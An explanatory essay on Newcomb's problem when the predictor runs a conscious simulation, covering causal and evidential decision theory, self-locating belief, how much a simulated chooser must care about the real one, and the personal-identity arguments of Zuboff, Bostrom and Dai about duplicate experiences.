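# Whether a simulated agent and the real agent share one self, and what a utility function not centred on the self requires

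## What is being asked when we ask whether a simulated agent and the real one share a self?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Several of its best-known puzzles involve a predictor, a person or machine that forecasts someone's choice and sets the rewards based on that forecast. The predictor could make the forecast by running a detailed simulation of the person and seeing what it chooses. If the simulation were conscious, it would feel as if it were the person facing the decision. The *real agent* is the original person, who receives the actual payoff. The *simulated agent* is the conscious simulation, which probably stops existing once the predictor has its answer. Whether these two share one self, and whether the simulated agent has any reason to care what the real agent gets, are questions for both decision theory and the philosophy of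 personal identity, which studies what makes someone one and the same person.

### Newcomb's problem

These questions arise from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person faces two boxes, a clear one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box, which decision theorists call one-boxing, or take both, which they call two-boxing. Earlier, a predictor examined the person and forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The person knows these rules, and also knows that the predictor is usually right and that the contents of the boxes will not change.

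A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In Newcomb's problem, the number is the dollars received. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 (no belief) to 1 (certainty). The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that the outcome will occur. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which credences to use in that sum.

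Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act using the credences the agent would have on learning that it had performed that act. Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) applies this to a predictor that is right nine times in ten. A person who one-boxes can expect 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. A person who two-boxes has a 0.1 chance of $1,001,000 and a 0.9 chance of $1,000, which comes to $101,000. So EDT favours one-boxing, as it does for any accuracy above 0.5005.

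In causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends only on what it causes. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and the person's choice can't change their contents. Let *p* be the person's credence that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing has an expected utility of *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has that amount plus $1,000. Because two-boxing is better for any value of *p*, a follower of CDT takes both boxes, even while expecting the opaque one to be empty. This argument depends on the predictor filling the boxes before the person chooses.

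### A predictor that runs a simulation

That order is less certain than it looks when we ask how the predictor gets its predictions right. A predictor could achieve moderate accuracy by sorting people into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and forecasting whatever most people in the category have done before. Neal doubts that this method could ever reach an accuracy of, say, 0.9999, because one person's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces during deliberation or a pencil lead snaps in the middle of a calculation. To account for such details, he argues, the predictor must measure the person's brain and body in great detail, simulate the person's thoughts and the room faster than real time, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated person does.

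Nobody can simulate a person this way now, and perhaps nobody ever will. Quantum physics forbids duplicating a physical state without disturbing the original, so Neal supposes a simulation that is very close but not exact. He mentions that a predictor could perfectly copy an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, but he sets that case aside because he treats Newcomb's problem as a question about how humans should choose.

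In the philosophy of mind, *functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, whatever material carries it. If this is right, a computer that reproduces the whole pattern of someone's thinking also has that person's kind of experiences. Neal assumes functionalism and concludes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious. He notes that if the simulation were instead a "zombie", which behaves like a person but experiences nothing, anyone who was conscious could infer that they were not the simulation. Neal thinks the case for two-boxing would then stand as before.

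*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, sets out the events in order. The predictor scans the real agent, then runs the simulated agent in a mock-up of the same situation, including the announcement that the prediction has already happened. The simulated agent chooses, and the predictor fills the real boxes to match. The real agent then walks in and chooses. The simulated agent's choice causes the million to be there or not, without any backwards causation, and the real agent's choice has no such effect. But both agents hear the same announcement and think the same thoughts about it, so neither knows which position it is in.

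### Knowing every fact except who one is

A standard illustration of this kind of ignorance comes from David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). Two gods inhabit the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about their world, yet neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more, but he would not have learned a further fact about the world, because he already knew them all.

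Philosophers had mostly taken the object of a belief to be a proposition, which Lewis had understood as the set of possible worlds where it is true. The gods have already narrowed the possible worlds down to one, but neither can ascribe to himself a property such as living on the tallest mountain, which one god has and the other, in the same world, lacks. Lewis concluded that believing something, in general, means ascribing a property to oneself. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, and someone who knows all the facts about the world can still be unsure of it. Lewis also used a case from the philosopher John Perry, in which an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of Rudolf Lingens and a detailed account of the library, and still does not know who or where he is.

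Some philosophers think such cases need no special treatment because they are instances of Gottlob Frege's puzzle about how someone can believe a thing under one name and doubt it under another. Torre and Weber reject this view in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, partly because objective information alone never resolves a self-locating puzzle.

The real agent and the simulated agent are in much the same position as the gods. Suppose the predictor gives both of them a complete plan of the experiment, including when the simulation runs and which room the real agent will sit in. Each could read the whole plan and still wonder which of the two agents he was. An agent facing the boxes therefore needs a credence that it is the simulated one, in addition to its credence about the money. Neal uses one half, though whether that is the right number is a separate problem.

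Wants can be self-locating as well. A god who knew all the facts could still wish to be the one on the tallest mountain. The utility function for Newcomb's problem is underspecified because "the dollars received" leaves out who receives them. For an ordinary chooser, "the dollars I receive" and "the dollars the real agent receives" are the same dollars. For the simulated agent they differ, because it will never have any money to spend, though its choice may bring the real agent a million dollars. A utility function is *self-centred* if its value depends on which individual in the world the agent is, as with "the dollars I receive". A *non-self-centred* utility function assigns values to whole histories of the world, described without words like "I" or "here". It may still favour one person, as long as it identifies that person by name or description.

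### Who had the idea, and what they took it to show

Lewis came close to the simulation argument. In another 1979 paper, which Neal quotes, he named simulation as the prime example of a process that could predict a choice, and suggested that one good way to simulate the chooser would be to make an atom-for-atom duplicate. Neal finds it strange that Lewis, like other writers in the literature, shows no awareness that the chooser might then be unable to tell whether he is the duplicate.

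Several people later made the connection independently. Neal (2006) recalls in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that he wrote a paper on the idea some twenty years earlier and that the journal *Mind* rejected it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson offered the idea as a new solution to Newcomb's problem in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger called Count Iblis wrote about it the following month.

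In his post, Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour. A person can base the choice between one box and two on anything, such as whether some remembered names have an odd number of letters between them. A predictor that always gets the choice right must therefore be able to get everything else about the person right too. Aaronson called this task "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution would suffice to solve every other problem in its class. He concluded that "a perfect simulation of you is you", so the real and simulated choosers are the same person, as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are.

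Aaronson's later version, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay on physics and free will, is more guarded. It describes two entities, separated in space and time, that are "tethered together" and "share common interests". Neal's earlier version (2006) requires even less. The simulated person merely has sympathy for the real one, or the person had always meant to give the money to a worthy charity, so it hardly matters who collects it.

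All these versions recommend one-boxing, but they describe different relations between the two agents. "Sharing a self" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the two are a single individual under two descriptions, as Twain and Clemens are. It can also mean that they will choose alike, which depends on how good the simulation is, or that they want the same outcome, which depends on their utility functions.

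Agreement in choice is the easiest of these to achieve, and it doesn't guarantee either of the others. Suppose two strangers go to an auction, each planning to bid on the same lamp until the price passes $100. Anyone who knows what one will do knows what the other will do, but they are still two people who want incompatible outcomes, since only one of them can take the lamp home. Both would say "I want the lamp", but "I" refers to a different person each time. A real agent and a simulated agent who both think "I want the million" could be at odds in the same way.

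Two different people can want the same outcome, as when two parents both want their child to recover. Neal defends this view of the simulation case, in which the real and simulated agents share a goal but are separate individuals. He denies that they are one person who necessarily makes one choice. People can choose at random, so if a predictor ran three simulations of someone who had decided to leave the matter to chance, the three might not agree. A commenter on *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* likewise treats the pair as two people making two decisions that will probably match, and compares their uncertainty to that of someone who knows he is descended from a famous person but not whether he is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

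### The premises of the argument

The argument for one-boxing against a simulating predictor runs through four premises.

1. A predictor can forecast people's choices with very high accuracy only by simulating them in detail.
2. Such a simulation is conscious, and up to the moment of choice its experiences are indistinguishable from the real agent's.
3. An agent facing the boxes therefore cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated agent.
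4. The simulated agent wants the real agent to get the money.

If an agent accepts all four, it will reason as follows. If it is the simulated agent, one-boxing makes $1,000,000 available to the real agent, and if it is the real agent, one-boxing costs it $1,000. Unless the chance of being the simulated agent is tiny, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. The agent considers only the causal effects of its act, so a follower of CDT can reason this way and will one-box.

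Within hours of Aaronson's post, a reader objected to the claim that accurate prediction needs simulation. The reader argued that the predictor has to forecast only which boxes the person will take, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the choice can depend on any feeling or memory the person likes, so the predictor can't safely ignore any part of the brain. The claim that the simulation is conscious depends on functionalism and on the assumption that the simulation is a good one.

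In the usual statement of Newcomb's problem, the chooser knows that the boxes are already full or empty. An agent who may be the simulation does not know this, and Neal grants that someone could therefore refuse to call the case a Newcomb problem. He would then say that a Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. He also sets aside the possibility that there is no real agent or real money anywhere, only the simulation, though he thinks this would be a major worry in reality.

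The simulated agent's concern for the real one does not follow from the other three premises, since an agent can be conscious and unsure who it is, yet care only about what happens to itself. When a reader questioned Aaronson about simulated worlds in 2005, he answered that the simulated chooser's goal is "by assumption" to maximise the real one's earnings. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same assumption, but expresses uncertainty about whether it is reasonable and concedes that the theory might fail at this point.

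## Why must the simulated agent care about the real one for the argument to work?

In his 2026 paper, Neal calculates the value of one-boxing to a chooser who might be the simulated agent. He assumes that a simulated chooser cares what the real agent gets. The calculation is simple enough that we can vary this assumption and see how the result changes.

### The payoffs for the real and the simulated agent

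Neal distinguishes four situations, according to whether the chooser is the real agent or the simulated one and whether the other agent takes one box or two. The amounts below are what the real agent receives.

| The chooser's situation | Chooser takes one box | Chooser takes two boxes | Gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real; the simulated agent took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000 |
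| Real; the simulated agent took two boxes | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Simulated; the real agent will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Simulated; the real agent will take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

The top two rows are the ordinary Newcomb problem. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both, so a chooser who is sure they are the real agent can ignore what the simulated agent did and take both boxes. In the bottom two rows, one-boxing is better by $1,000,000, because the chooser's act determines whether the opaque box is full. Neither act is better in all four rows, so a follower of CDT has to consider how likely each row is.

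The gain from one-boxing does not depend on what the other agent does, so the only credence that matters is the chooser's credence that it is the real agent. Neal sets this at one half because he assumes that nothing the chooser knows favours either position. The gain from one-boxing is then 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. The predictor's accuracy does not affect this figure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) get the same result in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*

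Neal also reaches this result by averaging the rows. If the other agent takes one box, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 on average and two-boxing yields $500,500. If the other agent takes two boxes, the averages are $500,500 and $1,000. One-boxing is better by $499,500 in both cases. The standard argument for two-boxing is that it pays more whatever the predictor has done, but in the averaged table the same kind of reasoning favours one-boxing.

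### Why EDT's figure is about twice as large

EDT gives one-boxing a larger advantage because it also counts what the chooser's act indicates about the other agent's act. Let *R* be the predictor's accuracy. Whether the chooser one-boxes or two-boxes, they should have credence *R* that the other agent does the same. By Neal's calculation, one-boxing is worth *R* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *R*) × $500,500, and two-boxing is worth *R* × $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $500,500. The difference is *R* × $999,000, which for a nearly perfect predictor is about twice CDT's $499,500.

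CDT and EDT get different figures from the same table because they measure different things. Neal explains that CDT measures the effect of one agent taking one box instead of two while the other agent's choice stays the same. If both agents switch from two boxes to one, the simulated agent's switch adds $1,000,000 to what the real agent gets, and the real agent's switch takes away $1,000. The total gain is $999,000, twice CDT's figure of $499,500. Under EDT, nearly all of this counts as the gain from a single agent's choice, because that agent's one-boxing is evidence that the other agent one-boxes too.

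This evidence is weaker when the predictor is less accurate. At *R* = 0.5, one agent's choice gives no evidence about the other's, and EDT's figure falls to $499,500, the same as CDT's.

### How much concern is enough

All the money in the table goes to the real agent, even in the rows where the chooser is simulated. If we treat these amounts as the chooser's utilities, we assume that a simulated chooser values the real agent's money as much as the real agent does. This goes beyond the usual terms of Newcomb's problem. In Neal's list of those terms, participants care only about the money they obtain themselves. For the simulation case, he separately assumes that the chooser wants to help the real agent, whether the chooser is real or simulated.

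Cooper and colleagues build the same assumption into their definitions. They assign a utility to each possible end state of the whole process, and the agent uses those utilities in every position it might occupy, simulated or real.

Neal considers only full concern and no concern at all, but it is easy to extend his calculation to the values in between. Let *p* now be the chooser's credence that it is the simulated agent. Let *k* be the *weight of concern*, which is how much a simulated chooser values a dollar that goes to the real agent. At *k* = 1 it values that dollar as much as the real agent would, and at *k* = 0 it does not value it at all. For a follower of CDT, the gain from one-boxing is

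*p* × *k* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

With *p* at one half and *k* at 1, this gives Neal's $499,500. If *p* stays at one half, the two acts are equally good at *k* = 0.001, and any higher *k* favours one-boxing. So the simulated agent can be very selfish by ordinary standards. If it values the real agent getting $1,000 only as much as the real agent would value getting $2, its *k* is 0.002, and CDT still recommends one box.

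The less likely a chooser thinks it is that it is simulated, the more it must care about the real agent's money. If the odds are *n* to 1 against being the simulated agent, its degree of concern, *k*, must exceed *n*/1000. That threshold is 0.01 at odds of 10 to 1 and 0.1 at odds of 100 to 1. With full concern, the break-even credence in being simulated is 1/1001. At any lower credence, the simulated agent would have to care about the real agent's money more than the real agent does.

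The chooser's credence in being simulated may differ from one half, depending on how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a coin, and on tails it simulates the chooser and fills the boxes to match. On heads it runs no simulation and decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. The chooser's credence in being simulated is then 1/4 or 1/3, depending on how it divides its credence among its copies. The break-even *k* is 0.003 or 0.002 respectively, so the simulated agent still needs to care only slightly about the real one.

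If *k* is exactly 0, the simulated agent's million drops out of the formula, and a follower of CDT takes both boxes unless it is certain of being the simulation. Neal observes that such an agent should decide as though it were the real one, since nothing it does as the simulated one could affect its fate. CDT then takes two boxes and EDT takes one, as in the original disagreement. A simulated follower of CDT reasons the same way and takes both boxes, so the real agent finds the opaque box empty and leaves with $1,000.

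### Other decisions need more concern, or less

The threshold of 0.001 comes from the amounts in Newcomb's problem, where the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the clear one. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* applies the same reasoning to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks a person for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the person $1,000,000 only if it predicts that the person would hand over the $100 on tails.

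The student assumes that the predictor runs its simulation only on heads. An agent asked for $100 may then be the real one, who would lose the money by paying, or a simulated one, whose agreement to pay would earn the real agent $1 million. The student gives each possibility a credence of one half and concludes that a follower of CDT should pay. With those numbers, the argument works if the simulated agent's *k* is even slightly above 0.0001.

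The simulated agent's concern matters less when its choice might make no difference to the prediction. Neal considers a predictor that simulates a person three times and predicts the choice that most of the simulations make. The chooser's credence in being simulated rises to 3/4, but a simulated chooser can change the prediction only if the other two simulations disagree. If everyone were certain to one-box, the simulations would never disagree, and a chooser could switch to two boxes and gain an extra $1,000 if it was real. Neal finds that the best plan is to randomise, taking one box with a probability of about 0.9998. On average, this earns the real agent eight cents more than always one-boxing.

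Both effects appear in an example from Cooper and colleagues, where the payoffs are also closer together. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each must either keep silent or testify against the other. Theodora decides twice, with a drug stopping her from remembering the first time, and Dorothea benefits only if Theodora keeps silent both times. Dorothea's utility is 3 if both twins keep silent throughout and 5 if she alone testifies. If Theodora testifies, Dorothea gets 2 if she also testifies and 0 if she keeps silent.

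In one version, Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her on each occasion and following the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Cooper and colleagues give her a credence of 6/7 in being simulated. They look for policies that Dorothea would not want to depart from if she expected every copy of herself to follow them. Two such policies are testifying with probability 1 and keeping silent with a probability of about 0.88. The second also serves the real Dorothea best.

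Cooper and colleagues do not vary how much the simulated Dorotheas care about the real one. If we model weaker concern by multiplying their gain from keeping silent by *k*, the cooperative policies disappear once *k* falls below about 0.57, leaving only testifying. So in this case the simulated agents need more than half of full concern to cooperate.

Cooper and colleagues call both twins self-interested. A simulated Dorothea will serve no prison sentence, so her "self-interest" has to mean caring how long the real Dorothea spends in prison.

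### Which wants give a simulated agent a reason to one-box

*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* leaves open whether a simulated agent would care about the real one, but remarks that anyone designing a utility-maximising agent would want to build this concern in. That seems right, since an agent with the concern is more likely to get the million. But the designer's reason does not give an existing agent that cares only about its own experiences any reason to change.

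In another online discussion of the idea, a commenter gave two examples to show how much the argument depends on the agent's utility function. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the real world has reason to one-box even if it is a simulation, assuming the real agent will spend the money on paperclips. An agent that wants as much pleasure as possible in its own future, simulated or not, has no such reason if it is a simulation, because the simulation will end before the million arrives.

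The paperclip agent has a *k* of 1 because the thing it wants is outside the simulation and the agent does not mind who brings it about. It needs no sympathy for the real agent. The same is true of the chooser in Neal's 2006 paper who had always meant to give the money to charity. Both have non-self-centred utility functions, whereas the pleasure-seeker has a self-centred one and a *k* of 0.

The forum post *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a group of agents who each have a *k* of 0. Its author first called them identical agents with independent utility functions, but switched to "identical egoists" because readers could take the first description for a contradiction. One agent gets $10 if she presses "sim" and $9 if she doesn't, while each of her copies gets $2 or $1. Each wants to end the game with as much money as possible and does not care how much the others make.

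Decision theory takes an agent's utility function as given, so by CDT's standards an egoist of this kind who takes both boxes has made no mistake. The simulation argument therefore can't show that every follower of CDT should one-box. It applies only to those who, if they turned out to be simulated, would still want the real agent to have the money.

The commenter who gave the paperclip example also suggested a way to make the paperclip agent take two boxes. The predictor could simulate an agent that decides the same way as the chooser but has a different utility function, such as one that values staples. A chooser who knows about this substitution and finds that it wants paperclips can infer that it is the real agent, and will take both boxes.

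Someone replied that the chooser could not know this. It knows only that the predictor is always right, and things would look the same to it whatever method the predictor used, so it can treat the predictor as a perfect simulator. This is a good answer if the chooser knows only the predictor's record, but not if it has learned about the substitution. In that case, though, the predictor might not stay accurate for long, because a simulated agent that also knew the method could tell from its own wants that it was the simulation, and might choose differently.

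### Is indifference to the real agent coherent?

Neal grants that the usual case for two-boxing would return if the simulated agent didn't care about the real one, but he thinks such indifference is unrealistic. He says a simulated participant has almost the same thoughts as the real one and can never be sure it isn't the real one.

The uncertainty does not support his conclusion. A chooser who may be the real agent has reason to want the real agent to do well, but the (1 − *p*) term already accounts for that. The value of *k* depends on what the chooser wants if it is the simulated agent. Suppose a hospital mixes up two patients' test results. Each patient may hope that the results in the blue folder are good because they may be his, even if he does not care at all about the other patient.

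The similarity of their thoughts is more important to Neal's case. In a footnote, he doubts that a simulated agent could coherently be indifferent to the real one. The simulated agent would need a concern for "me" that is separate from any concern for people who resemble it, however closely. But "who I am changes minute by minute", Neal argues, so this attitude would also mean having no concern for one's future self. Such egoism would defeat itself, because decisions affect only the future, and an agent who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have nobody to benefit by deciding anything.

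If this is right, an egoist has to care about people who closely resemble his present self, or he will have no reason to plan for the next hour. The real agent resembles the simulated one about as closely as anyone could, so leaving the real agent out would be arbitrary.

But people may care about their future selves because of continuity rather than resemblance. A later self grows out of an earlier one and inherits its memories and plans. A woman of thirty who pays into a pension is providing for a seventy-year-old who may share few of her tastes or opinions. If someone made an exact duplicate of her this morning, the duplicate would resemble her far more than the seventy-year-old will. She could still, without contradicting herself, save for her own old age and not for the duplicate's.

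The real agent does not continue the simulated one, although both continue the person whom the predictor scanned. If the simulated agent thinks of a joke while deliberating, the real agent won't remember it, though he may well think of the same joke himself. The simulated agent affects the real one only through what the predictor puts in the box. An egoist who cares about whoever continues him can therefore plan for his own future yet be indifferent to the real agent if he himself is the simulation.

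The claim that "who I am" changes minute by minute is also doubtful, because people can change without becoming somebody else, just as a tree remains the same tree when it loses its leaves. If "me" refers to a person who lasts through such changes, an egoist's concern for "me" already includes the future self, and resemblance isn't needed to explain that concern. Neal's argument works only if "me" refers to something that lasts no more than a moment, which an egoist need not accept.

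Neal could reply that continuity also needs a defence. The real agent has the same memories and plans as the simulated one, and it is not obvious why it should matter that the real agent did not get them through the simulation. The reply has some force, because almost everything the simulated agent wants dates from before the scan. Suppose it remembers meaning to pay off its sister's debts. Only the real agent can do that now, so a simulated agent that still wants its sister to be free of debt has a reason to one-box. But this reason comes from concern for its sister, and it would be the same if a stranger were going to pay her debts. A simulated agent whose plans were all for its own enjoyment would have no such reason, and its *k* could coherently be 0.

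## Do identical experiences make the simulated agent and the real one the same self?

If a simulated agent and the real one were the same self, the simulated agent would have a reason to take one box even if it planned only for its own enjoyment. The million would be its own money, so the agent would not need sympathy for others. People who think the two are one self usually point out that their experiences are exactly alike. Their argument has four steps.

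1. A self's experiences determine which self it is.
2. The simulated agent and the real agent have the same experiences.
3. Therefore the simulated agent and the real agent are one self.
4. Whatever is good for one of them is therefore good for the other, including a million dollars.

The word "same" can mean two things. Two neighbours drive the same car if each owns a blue Volvo of the same model, and also if they share one Volvo. Philosophers call exact likeness *qualitative identity* and being one thing *numerical identity*. A good simulation makes the two agents' experiences exactly alike, but there may still be two experiences, and a critic who thinks so can reject step 2. A critic can also reject step 1, because a person's identity might depend on a body or a continuous history. Step 4 is doubtful too, since experiences that match while the agents deliberate may differ by the time anyone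 spends the money.

### Exchanging two brains a quarter at a time

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff argues in *One Self* (1990) that exactly similar experiences are a single experience. He imagines that a scientist has removed your brain and put it at one end of an operating table, with an exact duplicate at the other end. Electrodes give both brains the signals your senses would have supplied, so you notice no change. Most people would say the table holds two subjects, each with its own experience, just as it might hold two ashtrays of the same design.

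The scientist now swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate, so quickly that the activity in both brains continues undisturbed. You seem to stay where you were and to still be wholly yourself. The same seems true after the second, third and fourth quarters are swapped. But by then all the matter has changed places, just as if the scientist had picked up the two brains and switched them, and in that case we would have said that you moved.

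Zuboff finds it implausible that the history of the exchange could make such a difference when the results are otherwise the same. He concludes that neither procedure moved anyone, because a single subject with a single experience was at both ends from the start. He compares an experience to a novel: a bookshop may have two copies of *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, but they contain one novel and one Huck, and swapping the first halves of the copies would not affect the novel. He thinks time makes no difference either, so it would not matter that the predictor runs the simulated agent before the real one deliberates.

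The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, replies that the exchange does not show that there is only one experience. At every moment there is a working brain at each end of the table, and each brain produces an experience. There are two experiences whether we say that the brains changed places or that they stayed put and exchanged their matter. This seems right. If two neighbours swapped the planks of their sheds one by one, they might disagree about who owned which shed, but there would have been two sheds throughout.

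Zuboff answers that selves differ from sheds. We can say that a shed is half the old one and half the new one, or that there is no definite answer to which one it is. He thinks we can never say this of a subject, because an experience is either wholly yours or not yours at all. His argument therefore depends on there being a definite answer to where you end up. Someone who doubts that can accept that there are two subjects on the table and that, after the second quarter, there is no answer to which one is you.

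Zuboff extends his argument to brains whose experiences differ. He supposes that two brains have matching experiences until one registers a jab in the back and the other a familiar voice. He can find no reason why you, the subject in both, should have only one of these experiences. Adapting a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, he also imagines that you could disconnect the two halves of your brain for an evening and send a concert to one half and dreary studying to the other. Zuboff thinks you would both enjoy the concert and suffer through the studying, although neither experience would include the other.

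Zuboff infers from this that the content of an experience does not determine whose it is. In his view, an experience is yours because it is immediate, meaning directly present to whoever has it. Since all experience is immediate in this way, he concludes that all conscious beings are the same person.

This conclusion makes the simulated agent and the real agent one self, but accepting it means abandoning step 1 of the argument. Identical experiences no longer matter, because the simulated agent is just as much the same self as any other sentient being. Zuboff accepts that self-interest should then extend to every sentient being. That weakens the simulated agent's reason to one-box. If the predictor is a conscious being who would have enjoyed the million, one-boxing only transfers money between two beings who are the same self.

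### One computation in several places

A less sweeping way to unite the two agents is to identify the chooser with an abstract computation. A long division, for example, is the same computation and has the same answer no matter who works through it. Under *timeless decision theory*, proposed by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of its computation wherever that computation runs. In Newcomb's problem, the simulated agent and the real agent carry out the same computation. If its output is "one box", the predictor fills the opaque box and the real agent takes only that box.

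In an online comment on this theory, Gary Drescher, who wrote about Newcomb's problem in *Good and Real*, contrasts two ways for an agent to think of itself. It can view itself as the abstract computation, which has several physical instances, and ask what follows from the computation's output. Or it can view itself as one of those physical instances and ask what would be true everywhere if it made a certain choice. Drescher thinks both ways recommend the same acts.

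Drescher finds it plausible to identify with the computation when the copies are nearly exact, but not when they have different aims. Suppose he and Yudkowsky play a one-time game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If they reason alike, each can expect the other to match his choice, so both will cooperate. But each man wants points for himself. The computation they share leaves out this difference in aims, so Drescher would not identify either man with it. He prefers to reason that if he cooperates, so will Yudkowsky.

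If Drescher is right that the two formulations agree, an agent can act on the link between its choice and its copy's without believing that it and the copy are one self. Even an egoist could one-box on this basis, as an egoist who follows EDT does. A follower of CDT would still two-box, but neither side needs to settle how many selves there are.

### Bostrom's case for two experiences

Bostrom asks how many streams of experience there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. He considers two views, *Duplication*, on which there are two streams, and *Unification*, on which there is only one. He thinks the views differ in more than wording, because the choice between them affects what we ought to do and what we can learn from evidence.

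Bostrom's moral argument concerns the decision whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain to the world, so pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. He adds that the universe is probably infinite, in which case chance processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, every pain that a human could feel would then exist regardless, and nobody could cause or prevent any of it.

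The argument about evidence also assumes a very large universe. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In a large enough universe, some observers will read 3.1 kelvin even if the true figure is 2.7, because something has deceived them. Bostrom argues that our reading is still good evidence because readings of 2.7 would be far more common than readings of 3.1 if 2.7 were correct. Under Unification, each exact experience would occur only once, however many brains had it, so the rare mistaken readings would count for as much as the accurate ones.

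He also appeals to intuition, writing that if Unification were true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34. This is less persuasive, because a defender of Unification doesn't have to say that the experience belongs only to the first brain to reach a state. In Zuboff's comparison with a novel, the second copy contains the story as fully as the first.

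The physicist David Deutsch also disputes the argument about evidence, in a passage that the blog post *Are two identical instances of a quale the same thing as one?* reproduces. Deutsch imagines that space has layers with identical contents, a million of them in London and only one in Oxford. If he woke in the dark, not remembering which city he was in, he would not bet on London just because a million times as many instances of him wake up there. He would count histories instead of instances, although he knows of no good way to count when the instances are simulations. If he is right, Bostrom needs another measure of how common an experience is.

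The moral argument is harder to avoid. A defender of Unification could say that a single pain is worse when more brains have it. But then the second brain would matter morally just as it does on Duplication, and it would be unclear what the defender meant by calling the pain one experience.

Duplication is enough to block step 2 of the argument from identical experiences if "same" means a single experience, but it does not show that there are two selves. Bostrom sets that question aside, noting that one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

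### Copper wires and fractions of a mind

Neal considers a Newcomb participant that is an artificial intelligence, which a predictor could copy perfectly. He asks whether running it on two computers, in identical artificial surroundings, would create two conscious beings or one. If the answer is two, he asks whether the same is true of a single computer that does every operation twice to catch hardware errors. If the answer is one, he asks what happens when some colours in the duplicate's surroundings are very slightly different, which gives it a tiny chance of behaving differently. He leaves these questions open and wonders whether the answer matters for anything.

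Bostrom's paper offers a way to deal with the error-checking computer. He assumes that running the right program is enough for experience and imagines a computer made of copper wires running such a program. Sliding a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component splits the computer into two thinner ones that run in step. Moving them apart afterwards changes nothing important. Bostrom concludes that the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could carry on alone if the other received different input.

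By this test, a computer that doubles each component but merges the results before the next operation has only one stream of experience. If the doubled parts ran separately for long enough before the machine compared them, there would be two streams for that period. Deutsch also asks whether he is more likely to be in a computer that uses a million times as many electrons for each bit. The test suggests he is not, because extra electrons in an undivided wire do not add a second computer. The real agent's brain and the predictor's computer, however, can run independently, so each has its own experience.

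In intermediate cases, where the insulation leaks and the two halves respond partly together and partly apart, Bostrom thinks there might be something like 1.78 experiences. To get fractions below one, he considers a computer whose components give the right output only with some probability, such as 0.99, but which happens to run the whole program without a mistake. We can imagine the same lucky run with less and less reliable components, until their outputs are purely random. A purely random machine is not running the program at all, yet there is no obvious point at which the experience would vanish. Bostrom suggests that its quantity shrinks gradually, perhaps to 0.85 of an experience, while its quality stays the same.

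Bostrom uses these figures only as illustrations, and he mentions the alternative that the number of times the program runs is indeterminate. Someone could also take the lucky machine as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough for experience. But if Bostrom is right, and if experiences determine selves, the number of selves need not be a whole number. Bostrom says that subjects, too, may come in fractions. If they do, Zuboff's argument from the brain exchange fails, because it requires a subject to be wholly present or wholly absent.

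### A hundred identical simulations

Even if identical copies have separate experiences, additional copies may not matter as much as the first. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai asks readers to imagine that everyone lives in a simulation. A hundred copies of it are running perfectly in step on separate computers, and the organisation that maintains them is short of money. It can either keep one copy running until the end of the universe and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all hundred and a 99 per cent chance of losing them all.

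On average one copy survives either way, so someone who valued every copy fully and equally would be indifferent. Dai prefers the certain survival of one copy and expects most people to agree. He attributes this to an intuition that extra identical copies add little value, so destroying some does little harm as long as one remains. He also notes that people see little value in a universe filled with identical copies of one blissful mind.

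One reader attributed the preference to ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that people are cautious with money because their first hundred dollars are worth more to them than their last. Explaining the preference this way would first require explaining why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth.

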